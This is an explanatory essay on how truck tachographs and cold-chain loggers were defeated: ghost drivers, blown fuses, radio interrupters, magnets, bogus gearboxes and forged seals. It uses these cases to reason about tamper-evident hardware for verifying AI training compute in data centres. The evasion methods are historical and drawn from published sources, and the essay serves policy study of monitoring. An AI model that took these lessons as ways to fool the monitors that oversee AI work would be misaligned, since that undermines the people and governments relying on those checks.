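# What tachograph and cold-chain tampering teach about monitoring AI chips and data centres

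## What are tamper-evident monitors, and why compare trucks with AI data centres?

A tamper-evident monitor records whether someone is keeping to a rule, and is built so that opening or altering it leaves a trace an inspector can find. One of the most widespread is the tachograph, a compulsory device that records the movement of a truck or bus and its driver's activities. About six million vehicles carried one at the end of 2010, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011).

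Governments turn to such monitors when they cannot watch the activity itself. No police force can put an officer in every cab, so the law limits drivers' hours, a machine in the cab records them, and inspectors check the record later. This system is vulnerable because the driver and the haulage company hold the machine and can make money by falsifying its records, while inspectors see it only now and then. European road transport has had this problem for decades. Researchers now propose monitors for the data centres where companies train artificial intelligence, and there too the party under inspection would hold the device.

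### The rule and the recorder

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2006) limits drivers to nine hours at the wheel a day, or ten on two days of the week, with a maximum of 56 hours in a week and 90 in any two consecutive weeks. After four and a half hours of driving, they must take a break of at least 45 minutes, which they may split in two. The official EU drivers' guide, *EU rules for working in road transport*, says they must also normally rest for 11 hours in every 24, and for 45 hours in a row after six days of driving, with some room to shorten both. The limits apply to goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes and to buses with ten or more seats. Since 1 July 2026 they also apply to vans above 2.5 tonnes that carry goods for hire across borders or within a foreign country.

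Officers can see very little of this from the roadside. They can weigh a truck on the spot, but a driver in the thirteenth hour of work may look much like one in the third, and the two-week limit includes driving done ten days ago, perhaps in another country.

A digital tachograph has two main parts. The motion sensor, at the gearbox, detects whether the vehicle is moving and how fast. A cable carries that signal to the vehicle unit in the cab, which stores the records, keeps the time and reads smartcards. Each driver has a personal smartcard, the driver card, which records that driver's activity. The card holds 28 days of records and the vehicle unit holds a year's, so a false record has to match in both places. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) also requires the device to log "events", defined as abnormal operations that may result from a fraud attempt, separately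 from "faults", which may come from a malfunction.

Many people handle this equipment. The manufacturer may sell a model only after a member state has approved the type, based on certificates for security, function and compatibility with other makers' equipment. The security tests set a fairly modest standard, requiring the certifying body to confirm that people with publicly available knowledge cannot exploit known vulnerabilities. An approved workshop, a garage licensed to install, calibrate and seal tachographs, then fits the device. It puts seals with its own mark on the vulnerable connections, including the one between motion sensor and gearbox. Approved workshops must also inspect the device at least every two years. Workshop staff have a special card that gives access to calibration, so a dishonest fitter can do damage that a driver with only a driver card cannot. The European Commission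 wrote in 2011 that "it is not possible to have security without trusted workshops".

The driver inserts the driver card and enters by hand what the tachograph cannot sense, such as work away from the wheel. The operator, the company that runs the truck, downloads the data and must keep it for at least a year. According to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, both are responsible for using the tachograph properly, and the law forbids falsifying, concealing or destroying the data. Inspectors carry control cards that let them read the data stored in the vehicle unit and on the driver card, at the roadside or at the company's premises.

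Trucks also cross borders, so the inspector may work for a different state from the one that approved the device, licensed the workshop or issued the card. A German officer who stops a Portuguese truck depends on the honesty of people Germany has never vetted. Most European countries outside the EU, and some in Central Asia, follow a parallel agreement on driving hours, the AETR, which extends this reliance to more countries.

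### What a false record is worth

According to the European Commission, staff costs make up 30 to 40% of a transport company's operating costs, and can reach 40 to 50% in the fifteen countries that belonged to the EU before 2004. Ross Anderson's *On the Security of Digital Tachographs*, a study that the British government funded in 1997–98, gives the example of a company that sends one truck in each direction between Dundee and Southampton every day. The trip is about 800 kilometres and takes about ten hours, too long for one driver to do every day, so the company needs four drivers. If it gets away with using two, it halves its driver bill. If drivers account for nearly all staff costs, this saves roughly 15 to 20% of the cost of running the route, enough to undercut an honest competitor.

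The pressure on drivers comes from above. Anderson cites a union poll in which 40% of employed drivers said they had been asked to exceed their duty hours in the previous month. Drivers are often the ones who falsify the record, even though the rule protects them.

The resulting harm is harder to estimate. The European Commission cites a European study that identified fatigue as the main cause of 6% of truck accidents, 37% of them fatal, and an American estimate that fatigue contributes to 30 to 40% of heavy truck accidents. The two figures measure different things, because fatigue can contribute to an accident without being the main cause, as when a tired driver is also inattentive or speeding. Investigators can rarely prove that fatigue was the main cause, and the Commission thought the 6% figure was probably too low. It estimated that accidents caused by fatigue among professional drivers,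 including bus drivers, cost about €2.8 billion.

Anderson counted about 50 deaths a year in Britain in the 1990s from sleep-related accidents involving heavy vehicles. He guessed that draconian enforcement might prevent half of them and that a breakdown of control might double them. He describes these as order-of-magnitude figures. Still, cheating saves the operator wages, while other people bear most of the harm from any resulting crash.

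Refrigerated goods raise a similar problem. The cold chain is the storage and transport of goods that must stay within a temperature range, such as vaccines or frozen fish, and a temperature logger records the temperature along the way. The carrier holds the logger for the whole journey, and may have to pay for a spoiled load if its refrigeration fails. Unlike a driver's rest, which a tachograph records, the goods go to a customer who has its own reasons to want the truth and can sometimes examine the goods themselves.

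### Proof, resistance, response and evidence

Engineers have several terms for how a device stands up to interference, which people often confuse in everyday speech. "Tamper-proof" would mean that nobody can interfere with the device at all, and is best read as an exaggeration. In 2011 the European Commission called the digital tachograph tamper-proof in a document that also listed the ways people were manipulating it.

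*Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, a survey Steve Weingart wrote at IBM, draws more useful distinctions. A tamper-resistant device is hard to open or alter. Weingart's example is the thick steel case of a cash machine, though he notes that thieves had begun to tow whole machines away with chains and four-wheel-drive vehicles. A tamper-responding device detects the intrusion and acts to protect what is inside, typically by erasing its secrets. For example, opening the case of some mechanical cipher machines wiped the key settings. A tamper-evident device keeps the marks of an intrusion but does nothing to stop it. One example is a white paint that bleeds red when scratched.

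Tamper evidence is cheap and light, which suits a truck, but Weingart points out that nobody will find the evidence unless there is an audit policy and people follow it. None of these protections helps against a cheat who leaves the device alone and lies in the paperwork. In a survey of British tachograph convictions that Anderson reports, most offenders did this.

Even when somebody does look, there may be no marks of tampering to find. The best evidence comes from tests of security seals, the tags and loops meant to show whether anyone has opened a container, by Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The team counted a seal as defeated if it could take the seal off and put it back, or replace it with a counterfeit, without detection. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported on 198 seals beyond those in the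 team's earlier work. The team defeated every seal it tested, quickly and with low-tech methods.

Four years later the count had grown. Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, described close study of 244 designs, half of them in critical, high-security uses and 46 in use somewhere in the world for nuclear safeguards. Again all of them failed:

| Measure | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat a seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
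| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies for a first attack | $78 | $5 |

Each extra dollar spent on a seal added an average of only 0.3 seconds to the time it took to defeat it. Expensive electronic seals did not do substantially better than cheap mechanical ones, partly because inspectors believed the electronic reader even when the seal was obviously damaged.

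These times are for practised attackers, and Johnston notes that becoming proficient often took much longer than devising the attack. He also does not conclude that seals are useless. About 60% of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures and another 30% had more complicated ones. More often than not, the remedy was to change how people installed and checked the seal. Most inspectors, for instance, had no genuine seal to compare with the one they were checking. The 2002 study found that users almost never made such changes.

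An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of a break-in, which the intruder can remove. Johnston proposed the reverse, and his team built prototypes that hold a secret code and erase it at the first intrusion. The intruder then has no evidence to remove and would have to guess the erased code to hide the break-in. An inspector who reports the right code also proves that he made the inspection, which managers otherwise have to take on trust.

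### Why anyone would want to check a training run

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. It often takes weeks or months and is spread over thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for this kind of calculation. Compute is the amount of calculation used, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that performed 10¹⁵ operations per second without pause would need more than 300 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days. Training on this scale requires a large building and a lot of electricity.

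That is the main reason governments interested in checking AI look at compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that an outsider can count and a supplier can withhold. A single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Verification here means confirming another party's claims about its AI work, such as how much compute a training run used, without learning its secrets. The party that claims to follow a rule is the Prover, and the party that checks the claim is the Verifier. The brief argues that rival powers that cannot check each other may slide into an arms race, whereas a working verification system could detect and deter violations and let an honest government show that it is honest.

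Current rules fall well short of that. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the technical options, finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures reported by developers themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. This is like relying on truck drivers to fill in their own timesheets instead of using a tachograph. There are proposals for better instruments, including some inside the chips, but experts disagree widely about them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board records expert estimates for such hardware that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

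The political demand grew during 2026. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the government should have the power to block risky training and that outside evaluators should work inside the laboratories. To block a training run, the government would need to know that it was happening.

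Axios reported in September that the United States and China had also agreed to open a dialogue on AI, and in November Presidents Trump and Xi discussed it in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in "The AI arms race has a new front". Any guardrail that limited training would raise the question of how each side could check that the other was complying.

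Writers on AI hardware have mostly looked to nuclear safeguards as a model for monitoring. The proposals that Ansari reviews include an agency patterned on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and a chip agreement patterned on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ansari also takes the technical standard from nuclear safeguards, arguing that hardware for verifying AI should aim to be tamper-evident, so that a state which attacks its own chips leaves marks for inspectors to find. The nuclear parallel fits the diplomacy well, since both cases involve rival governments and high stakes. It is less reassuring about the devices, because 46 of the seals that Johnston's team defeated were in use for nuclear safeguards.

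Trucks offer a different kind of evidence, a long record of convictions, inspections and redesigned equipment. The tachograph rules cover some 930,000 transport companies, nearly all of them small or medium-sized, with an everyday commercial motive to cheat. The comparison between tachographs and AI monitors is an inference based only on the structure the two problems share. In both, compliance with a rule is checked by a recorder held by the party that gains by falsifying its records.

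## How were paper and early electronic tachographs defeated?

Before the digital tachograph arrived in 2006, tachographs recorded a driver's day on a wax-coated paper disc. The disc sat on a turntable behind the speedometer and turned once every 24 hours. According to Britain's Transport Research Laboratory (TRL), three styli scratched traces into the wax. One trace showed the vehicle's speed, another the distance travelled, and the third whether the driver was driving, on other duty or resting.

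The driver wrote the rest by hand in the middle of the chart. *Council Regulation (EEC) No 3821/85* (1985) required the driver's name, the date and place at the start and finish, the vehicle's registration number and the odometer readings. Drivers had to carry their charts for the current week and for the last day they had driven in the previous week. The company had to keep all charts for a year. To help reveal tampering, the regulation also required that any opening of the case leave a mark on the chart, and that workshops seal the instrument and both ends of its link to the vehicle.

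### What an expert could read from a chart

To the naked eye, the width of a single scratch on a tachograph chart covers about 15 seconds of travel. *Swift, hawk-eyed tacho readers* (Semple, 1985) reports that Peter Needham, an analyst at the tachograph firm Lucas Kienzle, could fix a point on the trace to within one second and one kilometre per hour under a microscope at 25-times magnification. He then checked the distances against a map. He could usually read even the charts that some drivers had screwed into a ball and trodden on.

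Crude interference was also visible on the charts. Anderson's later textbook chapter, *Monitoring and Metering* (2020), reproduces one on which the speed jumps from zero to over 100 km/h several times around eleven in the morning. A truck can't accelerate that fast, so somebody had interrupted the power.

But even the most skilled chart reader could see only what had reached the styli. Lucas Kienzle's accident reports ended with the words "Subject to correct calibration", according to *It's topping the chart in forensic labs* in the British trade magazine Commercial Motor.

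Very few charts were examined this way. When an MP suggested checking every chart in Britain, Commercial Motor (1990) put the task at 115 million charts and three million working hours a year. According to Brignall's *Drivers accused of tachograph fiddle*, European rules required the Vehicle Inspectorate, the government agency that policed trucks, to examine 1.4 million charts a year, which is a little over 1% of that total.

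### What the convicted had done

The best breakdown of how people cheated comes from a January 1998 survey by G. Geldart of the Vehicle Inspectorate, which Anderson used in his study. It covered 1,060 convictions for tachograph offences, 854 of drivers and 206 of operators.

| Class of offence | Drivers | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural evasion | 68% | 71% |
| Interference with supply, cables or seals, electronic tachographs | 23% | 18% |
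| The same, mechanical tachographs | 2% | 3% |
| Tampering with the instrument itself, mechanical | 4% | 5% |
| Tampering with the instrument itself, electronic | 1% | 2% |
| Radio-controlled devices | 5 convictions | 1 conviction |

Procedural evasion is cheating that leaves the device intact and exploits the rules, papers or identities around it. In casual cases, a driver running late might set the clock wrong to fake a rest, or hide the day's chart and start a new one. Anderson thought that normally honest drivers often did this under pressure to deliver, and that an alert officer would probably notice.

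Other frauds took more planning. Some drivers passed off a hitch-hiker as a co-driver. Others gave a starting point whose name many villages share, so that nobody could check the distance. Spain, for example, has 17 places called La Hoya.

### Two drivers who look like four

Anderson describes ghosting more fully than any other procedural fraud. It means making records show more drivers than there are, so that each appears to have rested. In his example, a company runs its trucks between Dundee and Southampton with two drivers instead of four.

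Each day one driver leaves Southampton and the other leaves Dundee. They meet at Penrith, in the north of England, swap trucks, put new charts in the tachographs and drive home. Each of them drives for about ten hours every day, which is more than the law allows.

Each driver therefore produces two charts a day, but shows an inspector only one of them. Suppose that an officer stops the Southampton driver on Wednesday evening, on the way home, and asks for the week's charts:

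| Day | Actual journey | Chart the driver shows | What the officer would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Southampton to Penrith and back | Penrith to Southampton | The driver spent Sunday night in Penrith and Monday night at home |
| Tuesday | Southampton to Penrith and back | Southampton to Penrith | The driver spent Tuesday night in Penrith |
| Wednesday | Southampton to Penrith and back | Penrith to Southampton | The driver has rested and is going home |

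All three charts are genuine recordings. Each covers only half a day's work, so its driving time is within the limit. The locations also match, since Tuesday's chart ends in Penrith and Wednesday's begins there. The driver swapped charts in the middle of the working day, which left a gap of about 24 hours between those two. The driver seems to have rested for all of it, but actually went home to Southampton, slept and drove back. The officer could learn this only from the missing charts, and has no reason at the roadside to think they exist.

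This kind of fraud predates 1998. In a 1987 case reported by Commercial Motor, a prosecutor described the "ghost driver" as a chart with a different name on it. Commercial Motor's *Drivers used managers' names on tacho charts* describes a later case at a firm in Wrexham, where an examiner analysed 41 charts made out in the transport manager's name. Drivers had been using him as their ghost driver, and he lost his truck licence for 12 months.

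Ghosting usually needs the company's help, and the company also holds the papers that would expose it, such as pay records, weighbridge slips and ferry tickets. Anderson writes that company offices often burned down when inspectors demanded these papers, and he implies that the fires were deliberate. *Monitoring and Metering* adds that a remarkable number of truck companies worked out of cheap wooden sheds, far enough from the trucks to keep them safe from a fire. Anderson thought ghosting was even harder to detect in mainland Europe, where a driver might work from depots in France, Belgium and the Netherlands on successive days.

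### Interfering with the signal

In an electronic tachograph of this period, the gearbox signal was a series of electrical pulses. If the pulses stopped, the chart showed a parked truck, even if the truck was moving. Interrupting the pulses is a form of signal tampering, which means falsifying what a monitor measures before the monitor records it. Signal tampering and interference with the power, cables and seals together made up a quarter of the drivers' convictions and about a fifth of the operators'.

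Fitters often helped with the tampering. Some took bribes to seal the sensor in a way that let the driver free it without breaking the seal. Because workshops held the seals in common, prosecutors had trouble showing which fitter was responsible. At least one operator had its whole fleet wired so that drivers could interrupt the signal at will.

The most common methods were much simpler. A driver could replace the tachograph's fuse with a blown one and, if stopped, blame an electrical fault. On one truck this also disabled the anti-lock brakes, which were on the same circuit, but many drivers still did it.

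False calibration was subtler. A tachograph converts pulses into distance using a setting that depends on the size of the truck's wheels. Corrupt fitters would change this setting so that the tachograph showed about 90% of the true speed. That was well outside the legal tolerance for a tachograph in use, which was 4% for distance and 6 km/h for speed, but the chart looked normal. An inspector could prove the fraud if the seal was intact and the setting inside differed from the one on the vehicle's installation plate. If the seal was broken, the driver could blame steam cleaning, which often destroyed seals.

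The most advanced device in the survey was the radio-controlled interrupter, which sat somewhere in the truck's wiring and was operated by the driver from a key fob. It could make the tachograph show a reduced speed or a stationary truck, and then return it to normal. Police who stopped a speeding truck and failed to find the device struggled to get a conviction, because the tachograph was sealed, seemed correctly calibrated and contradicted their radar. Only six of the 1,060 convictions involved such devices, but intelligence suggested they were becoming widespread. Dealers were selling them at ferry terminals and transport cafés.

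### Why electronics made cheating easier

Anderson reports that the move from mechanical to electronic tachographs led to a tenfold rise in convictions for tampering with the supply. The older instruments took their input from a rotating wire cable. If a driver tried to jam the odometer, gear teeth would strip or the cable would shear, which left evidence of tampering even though nobody had designed the mechanism to do so. With electronic tachographs, a driver could interrupt the electrical pulses and restore them later without breaking anything.

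The tenfold figure deserves caution because Anderson gives no dates for it and does not say how many instruments of each kind were in use. It may be the ratio of convictions in the survey, whose percentages imply about 230 for interfering with the supply of electronic tachographs and about 23 for mechanical ones. If so, part of the gap could be because most trucks already had electronic instruments.

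*Monitoring and Metering* says that tampering with the instrument itself declined through the 1990s because interfering with the cable had become easier.

Regulators recognised the problem early but were slow to fix it. *Commission Regulation (EEC) No 3314/90* (1990) listed interrupting the power supply and the sensor as forms of fraud, and required electronic tachographs to mark the chart whenever the power failed for more than a tenth of a second or the signal lead was interrupted. The rule applied to newly approved models from July 1991, but to all new vehicles only from January 1996. Some makers also implemented the rule poorly. Anderson found that a driver could suppress one of the alarms on every model then in production.

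A second rule, the Commission of the European Communities' *Commission Regulation (EC) No 2479/95* (1995), protected the cable itself by requiring new vehicles with electronic tachographs to have a steel-sheathed one from January 1996. Weatherley (1996) reports in *Tough tachos needed in '96* that operators had to take thousands of new vehicles off the road for refitting because the legislation came late and cables were in short supply. The armoured cable reduced one common attack, but blown fuses continued as before. Anderson concluded overall that such improvements "just made the frauds more complex and difficult to detect".

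### How inspectors found out

Searching trucks was a poor way to catch people who falsified charts with hidden switches. In 1990 a court jailed a Cheshire haulier for conspiring with his drivers to do this. Staff from a truck dealership told the court that such switches were common in the industry. When a truck came in for resealing, they looked in the obvious places, and if they found nothing they resealed the tachograph. The only way to be sure was to strip out the whole electrical system. Commercial Motor's *Widespread fiddles* (1990) also pointed out that it was an offence to use such a switch but not to fit one, so a driver could claim to use it only abroad.

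That case came to light because one of the haulier's drivers crashed while his chart showed him in the middle of a rest period.

Anderson says that inspectors most often detected tampering by finding that the record did not fit some other fact. For example, a chart that shows only 600 kilometres for the 800-kilometre trip between Dundee and Southampton must be false. Enforcement officers could also run "silent checks", noting the registration numbers of trucks that passed a certain point and later comparing them with that day's charts.

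The most detailed account of such an investigation is about a small haulier in Wisbech, in the east of England. A traffic examiner, Clive Tanner, received a tip-off in January 1993 and later spent three months logging the firm's trucks in and out of depots. When police raided the firm, they found devices wired to ordinary switches in the cabs. The drivers admitted the devices existed, but Tanner still had to prove they had used them. He told Commercial Motor (1996) that the charts were no help because they were "almost too perfect".

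So he went to people outside the firm. Fuel receipts showed that the trucks had burned more fuel than their recorded mileage could explain. Shipping agents' papers showed more deliveries than the charts allowed for. The port of Felixstowe photographed every departing driver beside a date and time stamp. One chart showed a driver reaching Edinburgh, a trip of well over 600 kilometres, three hours after leaving the port.

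*Haulier and inventor jailed for tacho scam* (Brignall and Graham, 1996) reports that the prosecution put the hidden distance at 27,788 miles between November 1994 and February 1995. Spread over five trucks at 80 km/h, that is more than 100 hours of unrecorded driving per truck in at most four months. Tanner thought the true distance was probably double. The haulier was jailed for nine months, and the man who fitted the devices for £100 each was jailed for six.

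The method worked, but it took two years and a great deal of labour for five trucks. Tanner doubted that the Inspectorate would bring another case like it.

### How common was it?

Convictions cover only the fraud that inspectors caught and could prove. Cumbria Constabulary's *Operation Oulton*, an account of work against tachograph fraud, describes an inquiry into a small haulier where officers found 53 false records in four weeks, about two per driver per week. They suspected there were more, but had no supporting evidence that would satisfy a court. Most of the fleet had been fitted with wires that disabled the tachograph.

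This matters for the survey's main finding, that most offenders had not tampered with the device. The percentages imply about 730 convictions for procedural evasion and 330 for tampering of every kind. If tampering was a little over twice as hard to detect and prove as procedural evasion, the two were equally common. That seems quite possible, given how well drivers could hide a switch. The six convictions for radio-controlled interrupters surely understate their use severely. But interrupters would have to be about 120 times as hard to prove as procedural evasion to have been equally common, which is much less likely. Ghosting is hard to detect too, so the procedural figure is also too low by some unknown amount.

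Some tachograph offences were also minor slips. Pat Hagan, writing in Commercial Motor in 1998, quoted a solicitor with a case of some 58 offences, about 30 of which consisted of leaving a first name off the chart. The survey would overstate procedural cheating if it included such slips, though its title, "False Records", suggests that it did not.

Official counts don't measure prevalence any better either. According to Hansard (1998), the record of the British Parliament, the Inspectorate reported for prosecution 681 offences of interference with tachographs or their records in England and Wales in 1996–97, and 775 in the following nine months. The later figure includes Scotland, and neither includes offences that the police detected. The minister declined to describe the methods in case people copied them.

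There are only informed guesses about how common tampering was. Anderson found a consensus among well-informed people in Britain that perhaps 5–10% of drivers were persistent offenders and about half offended occasionally. Traffic examiners told Brignall that half of all truck drivers were tampering with their tachographs, a stronger claim, because Anderson's figure covers every kind of offence. One examiner said that half the vehicles his office examined had or had once had an illegal device. But examiners see the trucks that somebody already suspects, so their experience probably exaggerates the problem.

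Even the lower guesses are far higher than the official counts. Commercial Motor conservatively estimated in 1990 that 500,000 trucks and buses were on the road each day. If each had one driver, the lower guesses of 5–10% would mean 25,000 to 50,000 persistent offenders, or roughly 40 to 70 for every offence that the Inspectorate reported in 1996–97.

The persistent offenders tended to work for certain operators. When inspectors examined those operators' vehicles closely, 20–40% had signs of past tampering, such as defective seals, calibration faults and suspiciously loose wiring. Some of these signs have innocent causes, and none of them shows when the tampering happened. Some of the operators were large, including one with over 500 trucks and more than a dozen tachograph convictions. Anderson expected well-funded attempts to defeat whatever device came next.

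## Did the digital tachograph stop the cheating?

The digital tachograph did not stop the cheating. It blocked some of the old tricks with paper charts and electrical pulses, but cheats turned to magnets, simulated gearboxes and other people's cards. People still dispute whether fraud fell overall, because nobody collected the figures that would settle it.

Vehicles covered by the rules and registered after 1 May 2006 had to have a digital tachograph. The new device kept its own record of all driving, even when no driver had inserted a card, to stop drivers hiding their charts. It also used encryption to stop them interrupting the pulses from the gearbox.

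### From the gearbox to the card

The record begins at the gearbox, where the motion sensor detects a toothed ring turning and sends electrical pulses along a cable to the vehicle unit. *Cryptographic security mechanisms of the next generation digital tachograph system* (Colak, Bishop and colleagues, 2012) describes how the sensor and the vehicle unit protect that signal. The researchers worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research body.

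The sensor sends pulses to the vehicle unit unencrypted, and both devices count them. From time to time the vehicle unit requests the sensor's count, which the sensor sends encrypted. If the two counts differ, somebody has added or removed pulses on the way. The EU required encryption on this link to defeat the radio-controlled interrupters of the 1990s.

The vehicle unit converts the pulses into speed and distance. It stores the drivers' activities, alarms and calibrations, and keeps a second-by-second record of speed for the last 24 hours.

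Four kinds of smartcard give access to the digital tachograph. Drivers, inspectors and workshops each have their own, and the workshop card requires a PIN and expires after a year. The fourth, the company card, lets an operator download its records and lock them so that a competitor who later buys the truck cannot read them.

A vehicle unit must be able to recognise a genuine card from any country. It does this with certificates, which are signed statements that a particular key belongs to a particular holder. A European root authority signs each country's key, and each country signs the keys of its own cards and vehicle units. When a driver inserts a card, the card and the vehicle unit exchange certificates. Each then signs a random number that the other generated, to prove that it holds the secret key that matches its certificate. The vehicle unit also signs the data that inspectors download,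 so they can detect later changes.

The digital tachograph's signatures caused unexpected trouble in court. *Does Bob Go to Jail?* (Anderson, 2007) reports that judges disliked them because they appeared as strings of hexadecimal digits. The police instead used their standard procedure for evidence such as CDs, which satisfied the courts. They printed the record twice, sealed one copy in a bag for any appeal and filled in a log book.

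### Giving keys to people who may take bribes

The sensor and the vehicle unit need a shared secret key to exchange encrypted counts, and a garage fitter has to set it up. Anderson pointed out in 1998 that nobody knew how to load keys safely when the cheat might be paying the fitter. One supplier had proposed putting the same key in every sensor, so a single leak would have exposed them all. According to *Monitoring and Metering*, a telephone hotline for garages was no better, because garage staff had already abused such helplines to get unlocking data for stolen cars.

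The designers settled on a master key split into two halves. Every workshop card holds one half, every vehicle unit holds the other, and neither is any use alone. The sensor never holds the master key. It leaves the factory with a key of its own, plus a copy of that key encrypted under the master key. As Colak and colleagues describe it, a fitter then pairs a sensor with a vehicle unit in these steps:

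1. The fitter inserts a workshop card, and the card and the vehicle unit authenticate each other.
2. The vehicle unit reads the card's half of the master key and combines it with its own half.
3. The sensor sends its serial number. The vehicle unit sends the number back, encrypted with a key derived from the master key, and the sensor compares the result with an encrypted copy stored at the factory.
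4. If they match, the sensor sends the encrypted copy of its own key, which the vehicle unit can now decrypt.
5. The vehicle unit uses the sensor's key to send it a new session key. The two use this until the next pairing, which may be two years away.

The fitter can start this process but never sees a complete key. The vehicle unit also permanently logs each new pairing to discourage abuse, although one model used the same code for a new pairing as for a power cut.

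The split key still has a serious weakness because all of Europe shares one master key. The European Commission counted about 9,000 approved workshops and more than 1.5 million digital tachographs in 2011, so at least 9,000 cards probably held one half of the key and 1.5 million vehicle units the other. Colak and colleagues warned that a leak of the master key would endanger the security of the whole system, and that the design had no way to replace it.

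Pairing also cannot show whether the sensor is attached to a real gearbox, and cheats soon exploited this. It proves only that a genuine sensor is communicating with a genuine vehicle unit.

### Anderson's forecasts

Anderson wrote his 1998 study about a prototype of the digital tachograph, eight years before the device became compulsory. Such detailed predictions about a security system are rarely made before its launch. He returned to the subject in 2007 and 2020.

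| Forecast in 1998 | What happened | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Companies would hide excess driving by using one digital truck and one with paper charts | Both kinds were on the road together for about fourteen years | The opportunity was real, but nobody knows how many used it |
| Drivers would destroy their cards and use the 15 days' driving allowed without one | Drivers can do this, and prosecutors struggle to prove it | True, but nobody knows how often |
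| Inspectors would lose the detailed records that exposed fraud | Inspectors complained of this loss | True |
| Workshop cards would give their users power to erase evidence | They did | True |
| Criminals would copy and forge cards on a large scale | Neither the Commission nor Anderson later reported this | Cannot be judged, because the design changed |
| Much fraud would become almost impossible to detect | Inspectors went on detecting it | Not borne out |

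Anderson thought events had confirmed his warning about mixed fleets. In 2007 he noted that 15% of European trucks already had digital equipment, more than the 10% forecast, and joked that drivers must be happy with it. *Monitoring and Metering* puts the share at about 20% in 2008 and suggests that operators may have switched early because digital devices were easier to cheat.

That inference is weak. The European Commission put sales of new commercial vehicles at about 400,000 a year, which would mean 1.6 million digital tachographs after four years. The actual number was a little over 1.5 million, so any early rush was not visible in the total by then. Operators also had an innocent reason to switch, since digital records were saving the industry an estimated €286 million a year in administration. Early switching would also contradict another of Anderson's forecasts, that companies would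 keep older trucks longer and buy fewer new ones.

Card failures were rarer than Anderson had feared. In 1998 he cited failure rates of up to 7% a year for smartcards in heavy use, but *Monitoring and Metering* estimates that static electricity destroys perhaps 1% a year. Among the roughly seven million drivers he counted in Europe, that would still mean some 70,000 accidental failures a year, which is good cover for drivers who destroy a card on purpose.

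The loss of detail was more damaging. On a paper chart, the driver had to write the towns where the day began and ended. The digital version recorded only the country, and in some cases the region, which the European Commission called "practically useless for enforcement purposes". Inspectors had caught many cheats by comparing the recorded distance with the actual distance between those towns. They could not do this when the record showed only that a trip began and ended in the United Kingdom.

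Inspectors often checked only the driver card, which took one to five minutes to download. The vehicle unit held the fuller record and gave them a better chance of finding fraud, but downloading it could take 15 to 60 minutes.

Anderson's warning about forgery applied to a prototype whose cards shared secrets, so that anyone who broke one card could have forged others. He may have been right about the prototype, but it never went into use. The final design gave each card its own key and a national certificate, much as he had recommended. Colak and colleagues wrote in 2012 that nobody had defeated the security mechanisms in practice.

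### Falsifying the movement before it is encrypted

Encryption protected the message between the sensor and the vehicle unit, so cheats falsified the movement that the sensor measured. *Monitoring and Metering* describes a black box that simulates a gearbox. The sensor measures the box instead of the truck, and the false signal reaches the vehicle unit "as before, but this time beautifully encrypted". In 2007, about a year after digital tachographs became compulsory, Anderson listed the "bogus gearbox" as the latest trick.

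A much simpler method was to place a strong magnet near the sensor, which can stop it from detecting movement. The vehicle unit then receives a properly encrypted count indicating that the truck is parked. The European Commission reported that popular television programmes in the Netherlands, Italy and France had explained the trick. It also described altered sensor electronics and devices inserted in the cable, which made the record show a lower speed or no speed.

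Commercial Motor's *Tampering with evidence* (2010) quotes James Firth of Britain's Freight Transport Association as saying that nobody had predicted that a simple magnet could corrupt a digital tachograph so easily. In the first quarter of that year, police in the English Midlands found magnets on 30% of the foreign trucks they examined in targeted checks. Because the police chose which trucks to examine, the figure is weak evidence of how common magnets were on foreign trucks in general. The head of the Road Haulage Association thought that British drivers rarely used them.

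In one case, officers in Lancashire watched a 40-tonne truck drive into a check site, but its tachograph had recorded no driving at that moment. They searched the truck and found a magnet, and the driver pleaded guilty to falsifying data.

The security specification annexed to the Council of the European Communities' tachograph regulation had already listed such attacks among the threats that manufacturers must take into account. The list includes electromagnetic attacks on the sensor and attempts to manipulate its input, such as unscrewing it from the gearbox. For the second threat, the specification called for seals or something similar to reveal tampering where the sensor meets the gearbox, together with trusted workshops, periodic inspections and random police checks. It did not rely on encryption to deal with that threat.

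The system depended on its seals, but regulators took much less care over them than over the encryption. The specification required security mechanisms of "High" strength, a formal grade that independent evaluators had to confirm, but there was no common European standard or minimum performance requirement for seals. The European Commission found that their quality varied widely between countries, that some were fragile and easy to forge, and that anyone could buy fakes online. Some operators also put seals on newer devices that did not need them, to avoid fines from officers who did not know the rules. This made real tampering harder to recognise.

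### The European reply

The European Union responded twice in 2009. In January, *Commission Directive 2009/4/EC* required member states to check vehicles for devices that interfere with tachograph data, including any that alter the data "prior to encryption". The directive only creates a duty to look for these devices, "where appropriate" and with regard to safety, although *Monitoring and Metering* describes it as a ban on them. The directive also required countries to give their officers software that could show a vehicle's detailed speed profile before they inspected the tachograph.

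In December the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009) changed the device itself. The vehicle unit had to compare the motion sensor's signal with at least one independent source of information about movement, such as another moving part of the vehicle, the mobile phone network or satellite positioning. If the sensor showed zero speed for more than a minute while the other source showed movement, the unit had to record a "Vehicle Motion Conflict". An alarm was optional when the sensor showed some movement but too low a speed.

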